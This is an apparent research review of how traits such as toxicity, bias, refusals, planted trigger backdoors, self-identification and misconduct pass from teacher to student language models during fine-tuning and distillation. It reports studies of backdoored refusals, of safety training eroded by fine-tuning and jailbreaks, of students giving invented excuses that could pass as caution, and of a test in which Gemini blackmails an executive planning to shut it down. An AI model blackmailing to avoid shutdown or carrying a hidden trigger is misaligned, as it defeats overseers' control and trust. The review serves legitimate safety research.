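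The toxicity ratio of 24 in the first table is an artefact of the tiny gap, 0.6 points, between the control and LLaMa2-7B.

Answers averaged 346 tokens under a limit of 512, which might mean that the limit cut off many of them. Students can inherit length when the teacher is the stronger model, as Kimi-K3's student did in *Learning to Learn from Context*.

### Social bias and taste

BBQ, the source of the bias scores, asks questions about people that the accompanying text can't settle, so the only correct answer is "unknown". The score is

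$$100 \times (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times \frac{n_{\text{stereo}} - n_{\text{anti}}}{n_{\text{stereo}} + n_{\text{anti}}}$$

where the two $n$s count the wrong answers that follow a stereotype and those that go against one. Suppose a model answers 20% of the questions wrongly, with three stereotyped answers for every one that goes against the stereotype. It scores 10. The score would drop to 5 if the model made half as many mistakes with the same lean, or if it made just as many mistakes with half the lean.

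Mixtral's gender bias score fell from 10.05 to 4.65, below the 7.02 of its teacher, LLaMa2-7B. This drop was 1.78 times the initial gap between the two models, the highest ratio among the six categories; the lowest was 0.15, for disability. Despite this spread, Mixtral's average score across the categories ended very close to the teacher's.

Part of this apparently near-complete transfer probably has another cause, since average bias fell in all four pairs of different models, including when LLaMa2-7B learned from Mixtral, the more biased teacher. LLaMa2-13B's score fell from 11.1 to 9.2 with LLaMa2-7B's text and to 10.5 with Mixtral's. The less biased teacher produced the less biased student, but the two results differed by only about 30% as much as the teachers did.

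A model can also get a low BBQ score because it is weak. If it picks between the people at random, it is often wrong, but it leans in neither direction and scores near zero. Some of Mixtral's apparent improvement could therefore come from a further loss of skill.

StereoSet, which measures how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to an alternative, gives a similar but weaker result. A score of 50 means no preference. The two original models were within about two points of each other on gender, race and profession, and Mixtral's scores there barely changed. On religion, Mixtral fell from 65.5 to 62.1, while LLaMa2-7B scored 59.7. That drop is 0.59 of the gap between the two models, or 0.53 when measured against the control.

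Shimabucoro and colleagues also tested whether training changes which models' answers a model prefers. They collected responses to 805 prompts from LLaMa2-7B, Mixtral and the four models made by training each of those two on its own text and on the other's. They then had the models judge these responses in pairs. Training on text from one family made a judge favour that family's answers more than before. But unlike sentence style, a judge's preferences still depended more on the original model than on the new text, and the team thinks that replacing the original preferences would probably take more data and longer training.

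### Did Mixtral lose its safety training?

The main alternative explanation for the rise in toxicity is that Mixtral forgot some of its safety training, rather than inheriting the toxicity from its teacher. Fine-tuning on harmless data makes many models produce more harmful responses. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) confirmed this for models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 series.

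Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested whether the new text or the training process itself makes a fine-tuned model less safe. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-1B on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs from either Alpaca or Dolly, another general instruction dataset, excluding all safety-related questions. They trained other copies on the model's own answers to the same questions, then gave every copy 440 unsafe requests. The copies trained on the datasets' answers complied far more often than those trained on the model's own answers, which were only slightly less safe than the original. Similarly, Mixtral's toxicity rose far less after training on its own text than after training on LLaMa2-7B's.

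Fraser and colleagues also scored the toxicity of the hate speech that their models agreed to write. After fine-tuning on Dolly, both models complied more often. Mistral-7B's responses also became more toxic on average and more variable in toxicity, while the Llama model's changed much less.

In their repeated runs with identical data and settings, one version of the Llama model complied with between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests, depending on the random seed. The gap of less than one point between LLaMa2-13B's two toxicity results is therefore too small to be meaningful, but Mixtral's rise of 21 points is harder to attribute to chance.

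Lost safety training doesn't explain everything, because it should arguably have raised Mixtral's social bias too, and that fell. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) found that toxicity and stereotyping also changed separately in newer models. They compared ordinary assistants with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Under neutral instructions, toxicity averaged 17.7% for the ordinary assistants, 41.9% for models fine-tuned on worked reasoning and 20.3% for models distilled from stronger teachers. The rates of stereotyped responses were 4.9%, 4.5% and 10.5%, respectively. The models fine-tuned on reasoning were therefore more toxic but did not stereotype more, while the distilled models differed from the ordinary assistants mostly in stereotyping more.

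These models differ in more than their training method, so the comparison can't isolate a cause. Still, losing a single general tendency to be safe would not easily produce both patterns. Safety training may instil several separate habits that fade at different rates. Mixtral's longer answers may also have contributed to its toxicity score, because a longer completion has more room for something offensive.

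### Choosing among the teacher's answers

So far the student has learned from whatever the teacher happened to write, which Shimabucoro and colleagues call passive inheritance. They also tried "active inheritance", in which the developer selects text for a particular trait. For each prompt they gathered $k$ candidate responses, scored their toxicity with Google's Perspective API, and kept the least toxic:

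$$y^{*} = \underset{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_k\}}{\arg\min}\ \text{toxicity}(y)$$

The student then trained on the chosen responses with the ordinary SFT loss. This works with any score an outside tool can compute, because scoring happens before training and doesn't change the loss.

For this experiment, the team replaced the Alpaca instructions with about 51,000 text openings, about 11,000 of them fairly toxic and the rest milder. In the single-source version, LLaMa2-7B wrote all ten candidates for each prompt, so Mixtral again had a weaker teacher. In the multi-source version, the candidates came from LLaMa2-7B, Mixtral, Gemma-7B, Aya-8B and the much larger Command-R+. A baseline used a random candidate from the same pool.

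| Training text for Mixtral | Toxicity | Average of seven benchmarks | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.2 | 70.2 | 62.7 |
| LLaMa2-7B's answers to Alpaca | 86.5 | 65.6 | 50.9 |
| A random candidate from LLaMa2-7B | 70.3 | – | – |
| The least toxic of ten from LLaMa2-7B | 43.2 | 67.5 | 56.0 |
| The least toxic of five models' responses | 42.5 | 68.7 | 58.3 |

Selecting the training text lowered Mixtral's toxicity to 43.2, far below LLaMa2-7B's own 71.7, even though LLaMa2-7B had written all of it. Mixtral moved towards a small and unusually mild part of its teacher's output, although the transfer ratio of −3.4 would normally mean that it had moved away from the teacher. A teacher's average behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what a student can learn from its text. It matters more whether the teacher sometimes produces a good response and whether the developer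 can recognise one. Recognising one is easier for toxicity because an automatic scorer already exists.

Adding stronger models to the pool hardly helped. Five sources lowered Mixtral's toxicity by only 0.7 points more than LLaMa2-7B alone did. When the team selected for varied vocabulary in a separate test, LLaMa2-7B's own responses worked as well as those of Command-R+, which has over 100 billion parameters.

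Two of the paper's examples suggest that the lower scores reflect both new refusals and gentler continuations. One model had continued an angry political rant, but after training it declined and asked for respectful discussion. In the other example, the continuation of a violent monologue became a plea for help.

Shimabucoro and colleagues report that active inheritance did not considerably change general performance. That holds for LLaMa2-7B, but Mixtral lost 2.8 points on average and 6.7 on ARC-Challenge when its text came from LLaMa2-7B alone. Mixtral lost more on both measures after ordinary training on LLaMa2-7B's Alpaca answers, though the different prompts may explain the gap. When the team instead used Alpaca prompts and selected LLaMa2-7B's responses for length or vocabulary, Mixtral lost about 4 points on average, nearly as much as without selection.

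The random baseline also helps explain the earlier rise in toxicity. Mixtral ended at 70.3 after training on LLaMa2-7B's randomly chosen continuations, close to its teacher's 71.7, but at 86.5 after training on the same model's answers to Alpaca. Both runs used the same student and teacher, and datasets of about the same size. The results probably differ because the continuations showed how LLaMa2-7B responds to provocative text, while the Alpaca answers did not. Toxicity may therefore pass to the student when the training text shows how the teacher behaves in the relevant situations, and drift otherwise. The continuations also resembled the toxicity test in format, which could explain some of the difference.

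Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025), in *UniDetox*, had a small model write text specifically to reduce toxicity. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, on hate speech. They then generated new text by favouring tokens to which the original model gave a higher probability than the hateful copy did:

$$s(x_t) = \log p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{toxic}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

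Text chosen by this score alone tends to be incoherent, so they excluded any token that the original model considered too improbable. Let $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{toxic}}$ be the weights of the original and the hateful copy. For small differences between them, the score of a whole text $x$ is approximately

$$s(x) \approx (\theta_{\text{base}} - \theta_{\text{toxic}})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

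Training on $x$ pushes the weights in the direction of the gradient on the right, so training on high-scoring text pushes GPT-2 away from its hateful copy.

This derivation applies only to GPT-2's own weights, so it guarantees nothing for other architectures. Yet when Lu and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B on the same text, all three became less toxic, with limited damage to their general language modelling. A small model's text can therefore reduce toxicity in larger models from other families, at least when a developer designs it for that purpose.

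### Newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2024 design on current models, using a weaker teacher's ordinary text and measuring length, toxicity, social bias and benchmark scores in the same student. Mixtral and LLaMa2-7B both date from 2023. A current model with more extensive safety training might retain its original behavior better, or it might change more because it starts out safer.

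Recent comparisons of small and large teachers mostly measure skill. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) trained students of several sizes on worked solutions to math problems. Some small students did worse with a large teacher than with a small one, while larger students benefited more from the large teacher. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) tested distillation during pretraining, including with teachers smaller than the student. At the largest teacher training budget, a student with 1.7 billion weights gained 4.3% in accuracy from a teacher of its own size and 2.8% from one with 8 billion. Neither result shows what happens to a student's tone or toxicity.

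For social bias, the nearest equivalent is a study by Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026). *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* found that bias could pass from a deliberately biased Llama-3.1-8B to the larger Qwen3-32B. In the study's controls, text from an ordinary teacher reduced bias.

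## When refusals pass to the student and when they do not

Fine-tuning can change a model's refusals in several ways. The model may refuse a larger or smaller share of harmful requests. It may start to refuse ordinary requests, such as how to clean a showerhead, which researchers call over-refusal. Or it may acquire a backdoor, a rule planted during training that makes it refuse when a prompt contains a particular word or number, called a trigger, and behave normally otherwise.

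Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests can easily make it refuse harmless ones too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces this over-refusal to the usual training method, which pairs harmful requests with refusals. The model learns to refuse in response to cues in the wording, some of which also occur in harmless requests. A student could pick up such cues from its teacher's refusals even if the teacher never over-refuses.

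### Refusals can weaken without a permissive teacher

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. Fraser and colleagues later found the same with Alpaca and Dolly. So a student that refuses less after training on a teacher's text may not have inherited that tendency from the teacher.

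Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, show how large the effect can be. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on about 13,500 everyday questions from Dolly. Some copies learned from human-written answers and others from answers by language models. They then tested every copy on 886 harmful requests and, in a harder test, on 1,120 prompts that wrapped such requests in jailbreaks, instructions designed to trick a model into complying. Llama-3.1-70B rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of replies rated 4 or 5.

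| Model | Source of the training answers | Plain harmful requests | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No fine-tuning | 1.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | People | 47.2% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No fine-tuning | 5.5% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Itself | 5.9% | 21.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 64.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | People | 23.7% | 48.4% |

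Training on harmless answers written by people raised the smaller model's rate of harmful replies to requests without jailbreaks from about 1% to 47%. Schaffelder and Gatt suspect that the model forgets its safety training because human writing shifts it furthest from its usual output. Human answers were indeed much harder for the model to predict than its own. But this can't be the full explanation, because with jailbreaks the 8B model became more harmful after training on its own text than after training on people's. The ratings also overstated some of the harm. For example, a list of 52 nearly identical suggestions about stealing from an office received the top harmfulness rating.

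The 70B model also learned from a smaller teacher, an 8B model, but the changes in its harmfulness do not seem to be inherited. With jailbreaks, the 70B model's harmfulness rose from 14.1% to 64.1%, far above the 8B model's 38.0%, much as Mixtral's toxicity had exceeded LLaMa2-7B's. On plain requests, the 8B model was safer than the 70B model, yet the 70B model became slightly more harmful after learning from it.

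*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that even ordinary fine-tuning on the math problems in GSM8K substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, although training on harmful data reduced it more.

### Teachers with weakened refusals

To separate inheritance from this general weakening, König and colleagues compared students whose teachers differed in how readily they refused. They weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B in five steps and trained a separate student on each version's answers to as many as 1,000 harmless prompts. They used GPT-4.1 to judge how often each teacher and student complied with 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench.

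| Weakening of the teacher | Llama-2: teacher | Llama-2: student | Transfer ratio | Qwen2.5: teacher | Qwen2.5: student | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| Step 1 | 4% | 3% | 0.33 | 5% | 7% | 1.00 |
| Step 2 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| Step 3 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| Step 4 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
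| Step 5 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

Each ratio at step 1 is based on a single response. After that, Qwen's students complied more as their teachers did, while Llama's students stayed close to the control until the teacher complied with 94% of the requests. König and colleagues attribute this threshold to stronger safety training in Llama-2. The same step weakened the two teachers by different amounts, but their students still differed when the teachers' compliance was similar. A Llama teacher that complied with 45% of the requests left its student 3 points above the control, while a Qwen teacher that complied with 59% left its student 19 points above.

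The control only partly solves the baseline problem. Training a student on its own text probably disturbs it less than training it on an altered model's text, and the extra disturbance might weaken refusals whatever the alteration was. König and colleagues say future work should include teachers altered in random, unrelated ways as a comparison. Without that comparison, the ratios may overstate how much the students inherited. Also, 19% of the Llama teacher's replies at step 5 were incoherent.

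In both cases the student and teacher started from identical weights, so the results don't show whether weakened refusals would pass to a student from another model family. Tang and Yen trained students from other families and found no consistent difference in refusals, although the students did inherit a willingness to make choices that risk harm. But the teachers hardly differed in refusals either. The Qwen teachers complied with between 4.5% and 5.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts, so there was little difference for the students to inherit.

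### A capability that passed and a refusal that did not

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, report the clearest result against the idea that dispositions pass more easily than capabilities. They trained some teachers on benchmark questions, planted a triggered refusal in others, and tested whether each trait passed to the students.

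The teachers were versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-4B. Each taught an unmodified copy of the same model and a smaller model from the same developer (Qwen3-0.6B or Gemma-2B), so no student was larger than its teacher.

The benchmark teachers learned the answers to 448 questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, or 1,119 training questions from ARC-Challenge. The refusal teachers trained on about 1,000 requests. Half of these contained a trigger and were always paired with the same apology for being unable to follow the instruction. The team tried four triggers: an invented word, two separate five-digit numbers, and a set of three common words scattered through the prompt.

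The students trained on either the teacher's answers to 3,000 general questions from Dolly or 3,000 number sequences that the teacher had continued. Neither dataset included the benchmark questions or the examples that planted the refusal. For each kind of data, one student trained on the text alone and another on the teacher's probabilities for the 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The table gives averages over the four student models, in per cent.

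| Trait | Teachers | Students before | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 60.61 | 26.25 | 29.42 | 28.15 | 31.06 | 31.06 |
| ARC-Challenge | 84.60 | 72.74 | 75.09 | 74.66 | 75.90 | 75.24 |
| Refusal after the three-word trigger | 99.50 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 5.00 | 1.12 | 57.50 |
| Refusal, average of four triggers | 99.62 | 2.19 | 2.12 | 9.91 | 1.31 | 31.03 |

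Training on Dolly text raised the students' average GPQA score from 26.25% to 31.06%, which closed 14% of the gap to the teachers. But the planted refusal didn't pass through text. After the three-word trigger, students trained on text refused 0% to 3% of the time, while their teachers refused 99% to 100%. Across all four triggers, the students refused slightly less often than the original models. When trained on the teacher's probabilities instead, the Gemma-4B student refused 85.5% of prompts that contained the three-word trigger.

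Students that had learned the refusal from probabilities almost never repeated the planted apology. Some made up a reason instead. One declined to write a database query, saying the trigger word wasn't valid in the query language. Another, asked for the five best countries to visit in a prompt containing "19152", suggested that the year might be a mistake. Someone checking the model could easily mistake these replies for sensible caution.

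### Testing the result

The benchmark half of the finding is weaker. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores 25% on average, and the students started between 24.2% and 29.3%. The test has only 198 questions, so an average gain of 4.81 points means nine or ten more correct answers per student, and the sampling error on a single score is about 6 points either way. Most experiments were also run only once.

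Mansurov and colleagues ran a control in which Qwen3-0.6B learned from a teacher without the benchmark training. When the text was number sequences, the control gained 2.02 points on GPQA and the benchmark teacher's student gained 3.54, a difference of three questions. With Dolly text, the control gained nothing and the benchmark teacher's student gained 5.05 points. ARC-Challenge gives better evidence for Qwen3-0.6B because it is a larger test. The model scored 57.25% there after learning from the benchmark teacher's Dolly answers and 49.23% after learning from the control teacher's. However, neither Gemma student gained even one point on ARC-Challenge from text. Gemma-4B started at 89.42%, slightly above its own teacher, so it had nothing to gain.

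Whether the students gained knowledge is also doubtful. The GPQA teachers had trained on the test questions, so their high scores reflect memorised answers. The ARC-Challenge test questions were new to the teachers, so the students' gains there can't come from memorised answers. But all the benchmark teachers had practised answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and their students may have inherited some of that skill, which is closer to a format than to scientific knowledge. Testing the GPQA teachers' students on ARC-Challenge would help distinguish this skill from knowledge.

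The refusal half is much firmer, since the gap between 1% and 57.5% is large and training on text did not pass on the refusal with any trigger in either family. The text still had some effect, though. Mansurov and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the planted apology after a trigger. For Gemma-4B, the typical probability per token was 4% before training, 25% after training on Dolly text and 56% after training on Dolly probabilities. This measurement had no control student, so part of the rise may come from learning to write like any assistant.

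In every pair, the teacher and student come from the same model family, and in half the pairs the student started from the teacher's original weights. The experiment therefore can't show whether an unrelated model would make the same benchmark gains, or what a stronger student would learn from a weaker teacher.

### Broad traits and conditional traits

Mansurov and colleagues explain the contrast by how much of the teacher's text each trait affects. In their view, benchmark training shifts the teacher's word choices slightly almost everywhere, so even unrelated text carries a signal. A backdoor changes the teacher only when the trigger is present. Write $q_0$ for the teacher's probabilities before someone plants the backdoor and $q_b$ for those afterwards. An ideal backdoor satisfies

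$$q_b(a \mid c) = q_0(a \mid c) \quad \text{for every token } a \text{ and every context } c \text{ without the trigger}$$

In that case, both versions of the teacher produce the same distribution of text when the trigger is absent, so no student can learn the difference from that text. If a trigger occurred by chance in one out of 10,000 prompts, a set of 3,000 prompts would have about a 74% chance of not containing it.

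Real backdoors may respond weakly to part of their trigger, which may be why a teacher's probabilities pass on more of the refusal behavior than its text does. The trigger's three words were common in the training data, so some of them appear in ordinary questions. Suppose that 200 of 3,000 questions contain part of the trigger, and that this raises the chance of a refusal on each from zero to 1%. The sampled text would contain about two refusals, which could easily have little effect on the student. The teacher's probabilities would show the increase for all 200 questions.

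The results fit this account fairly well. With Dolly probabilities, the Gemma-4B student refused 85.5% of prompts with the three-word trigger and 41.5% to 46% of prompts with the others. But an invented word is unlikely to appear in the Dolly questions, and 41.5% is still a high refusal rate, so the probabilities also seem to carry the rule in some less direct way. Text does not always block a backdoor either. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri and colleagues (2025) found that triggers built from common words could survive training on text, although ordinary triggers mostly did not.

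Mansurov and colleagues compared a broad capability with a conditional disposition, so their experiment can't show whether the type of trait or its breadth mattered. A fuller test would add a broad disposition, such as a general change in willingness to refuse, and a conditional capability, such as knowledge that the teacher reveals only after a trigger. König and colleagues came closest to testing a broad disposition, because they altered their teachers on every prompt, including harmless ones. At the two strongest settings, their students closed between 25% and 61% of the gap, compared with 14% for GPQA. The models and measures differ too much to rank these figures, but the figures give no reason to think that refusals in general transfer poorly.

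A well-behaved model's ordinary refusals are also conditional, since harmful content triggers them. On everyday prompts, its answers may look much like a permissive model's, which would explain why students trained on harmless text often lose refusals that their teachers have. A developer who wants a student to learn a weaker teacher's refusals should probably include harmful requests among the training prompts.

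### Passing on refusals without over-refusal

Conversely, training on many refusals may make the student refuse too much. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) tested this by altering each of four models to refuse almost everything, including at least 95% of 805 harmless instructions. Each altered model was the teacher, and its unaltered version was the student.

Li and colleagues used on-policy distillation, with 100 harmful requests as prompts, so the student never trained on the teacher's text. The training also ignored most of the vocabulary. The team picked a set $S$ of 50 tokens that the teacher favoured when refusing, such as "Sorry" and "illegal", and used the loss

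$$\ell = \sum_{v \in S} p_s(v)\,\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

at each position, where $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each student answered on seven safety tests, the share of harmless instructions it refused, and transfer ratios calculated from these figures.

| Student | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Transfer ratio | Harmless instructions refused, before and after | Transfer ratio |
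|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% → 0.91% | 0.70 | 2.24% → 3.98% | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% → 1.48% | 0.68 | 1.37% → 2.73% | 0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% → 4.06% | 0.23 | 2.11% → 2.24% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% → 3.54% | 0.06 | 1.61% → 1.24% | 0.00 |

The Qwen students took on most of the teacher's caution about harmful requests but almost none of its tendency to refuse harmless ones, although their few refusals of harmless instructions nearly doubled. The Llama students changed little in either respect, possibly because Li and colleagues trained them with a learning rate ten times lower. For all four students, the average score on five tests of general ability changed by less than a point.

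The teachers refused everything, but the Qwen students learned to refuse mainly harmful requests. The most likely reason is that they trained only on the teachers' responses to harmful requests. Limiting the loss to 50 tokens may also have helped. Li and colleagues tested how that limit affected mathematics and programming, but not how it affected over-refusal.

Refusals can be fragile. In one failed variant, the team used the unaltered Llama-3-8B's replies to choose the 50 tokens, and the list filled up with line breaks. The student learned to insert pointless paragraph breaks, and its rate of harmful answers on JailbreakBench rose from 1% to 75%.

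### How little text can settle a refusal

In some models, the first sentence of the reasoning can determine whether the model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a student trained on about 800,000 samples from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They supplied the first sentence of this model's reasoning, let it continue 15 times, and scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.

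On one request, about identity theft, the average score was 0.98 when the opening sentence presented the question as something the model itself was trying to figure out, and 0.00 when it described someone asking the model how to do this. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, another student of the same teacher, scored 1.00 and 0.13 with the same two sentences. The two models differed more with a third opening, scoring 0.18 and 0.58.

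Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students may have inherited these associations from DeepSeek-R1. But the meaning of the sentences might have swayed an unrelated model in the same way. Testing a student of a different teacher could help settle this. The team chose requests where the outcome varied between attempts, so most refusals are probably more stable than these. In GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model with explicit safety training, the decision on such requests formed more gradually during its reasoning.

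If this sensitivity is common among distilled models, refusals may depend on something as easy to copy as tone. A student could learn from its teacher to open every answer by treating the question as its own puzzle, and this habit could lead it to comply with harmful requests even if the training text contained no harmful requests or refusals.

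## Self-identification, distress and misconduct across model families

Several experiments from 2026 tested dispositions more complex than tone or refusal: which company's model a student says it is, how it responds to a user who keeps telling it that it is wrong, and whether it will blackmail someone or deny well-documented events. Most paired a teacher and a student from different families, so shared starting weights can't explain those results. Few also tested the students' knowledge or reasoning, so they provide less evidence about capabilities. For many pairs, we know which model was larger but not which was stronger.

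### Which model the student says it is

Researchers collected answers to 1,000 everyday questions from several commercial assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and dropped any item that mentioned AI, a model or its developer. They fine-tuned open models on one assistant's answers at a time, and fine-tuned control models on answers written by people. They asked each fine-tuned model 22 questions about its identity, such as "who do you work for lol", eight times each.

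OLMo-3-32B, a pretrained model with no assistant training, identified as Claude in 2.8% of its replies after fine-tuning on the human answers and in 52.8% after fine-tuning on Sonnet 4's. It identified as a GPT model in 45.5% of replies after the human answers and 70.5% after GPT-4o's. Answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 had little effect. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, but their assistants were almost certainly stronger than the pretrained OLMo model.

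Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a large model already trained as an assistant, identified as Claude in 4.0% of replies after fine-tuning on the human answers and 40.3% after fine-tuning on Sonnet 4's. Qwen is newer than Sonnet 4 and may have been the stronger model here, but the researchers reported no benchmark scores for either.

Pretraining is the likely explanation. ChatGPT is mentioned 62.8 million times in OLMo-3's pretraining data, and recent web text includes many conversations with named assistants. A model can learn from such text to associate a style with a name, so that fine-tuning on the style makes the model more likely to use the name. Pythia, whose pretraining data predates ChatGPT, was the only base model that did not identify as GPT more often after learning from GPT-4o. The students also tended to name older, much-discussed versions of an assistant instead of the version that had taught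 them.

To test whether style was responsible, the researchers had another model rewrite Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English without formatting, so that a list of places became sentences like "Brazil have many cities." This removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three students. The third, DeepSeek-V3.1, kept 28 of the original 66 percentage points, which suggests that it also responded to the content of the answers.

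A follow-up experiment separated the model that wrote the text from the model whose style it copied. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered the same 1,000 questions while imitating one another, and the researchers fine-tuned three open models, the students, on these answers. To measure the imitation, they used a classifier trained to tell the three assistants' ordinary answers apart, which was 82% accurate. On average, the score for the imitated assistant rose by 13.7 percentage points in the imitations and by 10.6 points in the students' own writing. Yet the students identified as the imitated assistant only 0.3 points more often, a difference that could easily be chance. They still identified with the true author's family 17.7 points more often than controls trained on human answers.

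So a student can pick up an imitated style without the name that goes with it. The imitation may just have been too faint to change the name, though, since the classifier still found more of the true author's style than of the imitated one in 35 of the 36 students. The 17.7 points probably overstate the transfer, because training on human answers also made GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V3.1 less likely to give their usual identities. GPT-OSS also already identified as a GPT model before it learned from GPT-4o.

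In the one case the first group checked, a Qwen student that often identified as Claude did not adopt its teacher's opinions. The group asked it 20 questions on topics that are politically sensitive in China. In all five of its replies about Taiwan, the student called the island an inalienable part of China, while Sonnet 4 described Taiwan's status as contested.

### The same prompts with different teachers

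Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reported that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining combined with SFT, and not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. A developer might hope to remove an unwanted trait by deleting the SFT examples that display it. Engels and Nanda (2026), of Google DeepMind, investigated why this often fails in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*

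They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: distress, doubt about the date, and blackmail. To measure distress, they repeatedly told the model that it was wrong and had another model rate its negative emotion from 0 to 10. For doubt about the date, they asked Gemini to summarise documents from 2026 and counted how often, across 800 prompts, it responded that it could not really be 2026. They tested for blackmail with a modified version of a contrived test by Anthropic, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down.

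The team took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of OLMo 3, an open model that shows none of these traits. They fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on these prompts with answers from different teachers: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GLM 5.1, or the mixture of QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 that OLMo's developers had used. The prompts and the student stayed the same, so differences between the results must come from the answers or from chance variation between runs.

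Doubt about the date and blackmail both varied with the teacher. They persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 did. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's scores also moved toward the teacher's. But students doubted the date less than their teachers did and blackmailed more, so Engels and Nanda reject the idea that a student simply copies its teacher's behavior.

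Distress, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual SFT data to OLMo's prompts, and after that the choice of teacher made no significant difference. OLMo's prompts may contain too little about responding to repeated criticism to change the tendency the student had from pretraining. In support of this, a pretrained OLMo model showed much less distress than Gemini after training on the same data.

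Google does not publish the sizes of its models, but Pro is the more capable Gemini line, so the Gemini pair probably had a stronger teacher and a weaker student. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025 and were probably weaker than the finished Gemini 3 Flash. If so, text from weaker teachers gave a strong pretrained model a better disposition than text from its own family did. The student had no assistant habits to overwrite, which makes this an easier case than changing a finished model. The team did not report how the training affected the student's knowledge or reasoning.

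### Deleting an example or replacing it

Engels and Nanda next looked for the prompts that mattered most by testing several subsets of the 10,000. One subset contained the 540 prompts where either Gemini or one of OLMo's teachers had played a role, and another contained the 734 where an answer mentioned a date.

The student blackmailed when Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only the role-play prompts, but not when OLMo's teachers answered those and Gemini answered all the others. Date doubt likewise depended on which model answered the date prompts. But deleting either set of prompts from the Gemini data had almost no effect on the corresponding trait.

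A simple weighted average reproduces this pattern. Suppose the student's tendency to blackmail is

$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $b_i$ is 1 if Gemini wrote answer $i$ and 0 if OLMo's teachers did, and $w_i$ is how much that answer bears on the blackmail test. Give each of the 540 role-play answers a weight of 1 and each of the other 9,460 a weight of 0.01, so that the others weigh 94.6 in total. With Gemini's answers throughout, $s$ is 1. Replacing the role-play answers lowers it to 94.6/634.6, or 0.15. Deleting them leaves only the faint evidence from the other answers, but as nothing contradicts it, $s$ is still 1.

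These weights are invented, and the real results were messier. Almost every subset the team tried affected the blackmail rate. Using Gemini's answers on 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1% of the total, raised it noticeably. The average also doesn't explain why Gemini's ordinary answers carry any tendency to blackmail, which is the strangest part of the finding. The team suggests that the student either infers a whole persona from the text or generalises from mild versions of the behaviour that the filter missed. They call their results preliminary.

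*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) compares deletion and replacement under more controlled conditions, though with openly harmful text instead of an ordinary teacher's. Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on an equal mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harm starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. He then either deleted a random share of the bad answers or had Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite replace each of them with a correct answer to the same question. The table shows the share of coherent answers to 56 unrelated questions that a judge model rated as misaligned.

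| Bad answers changed | Deleted | Replaced |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

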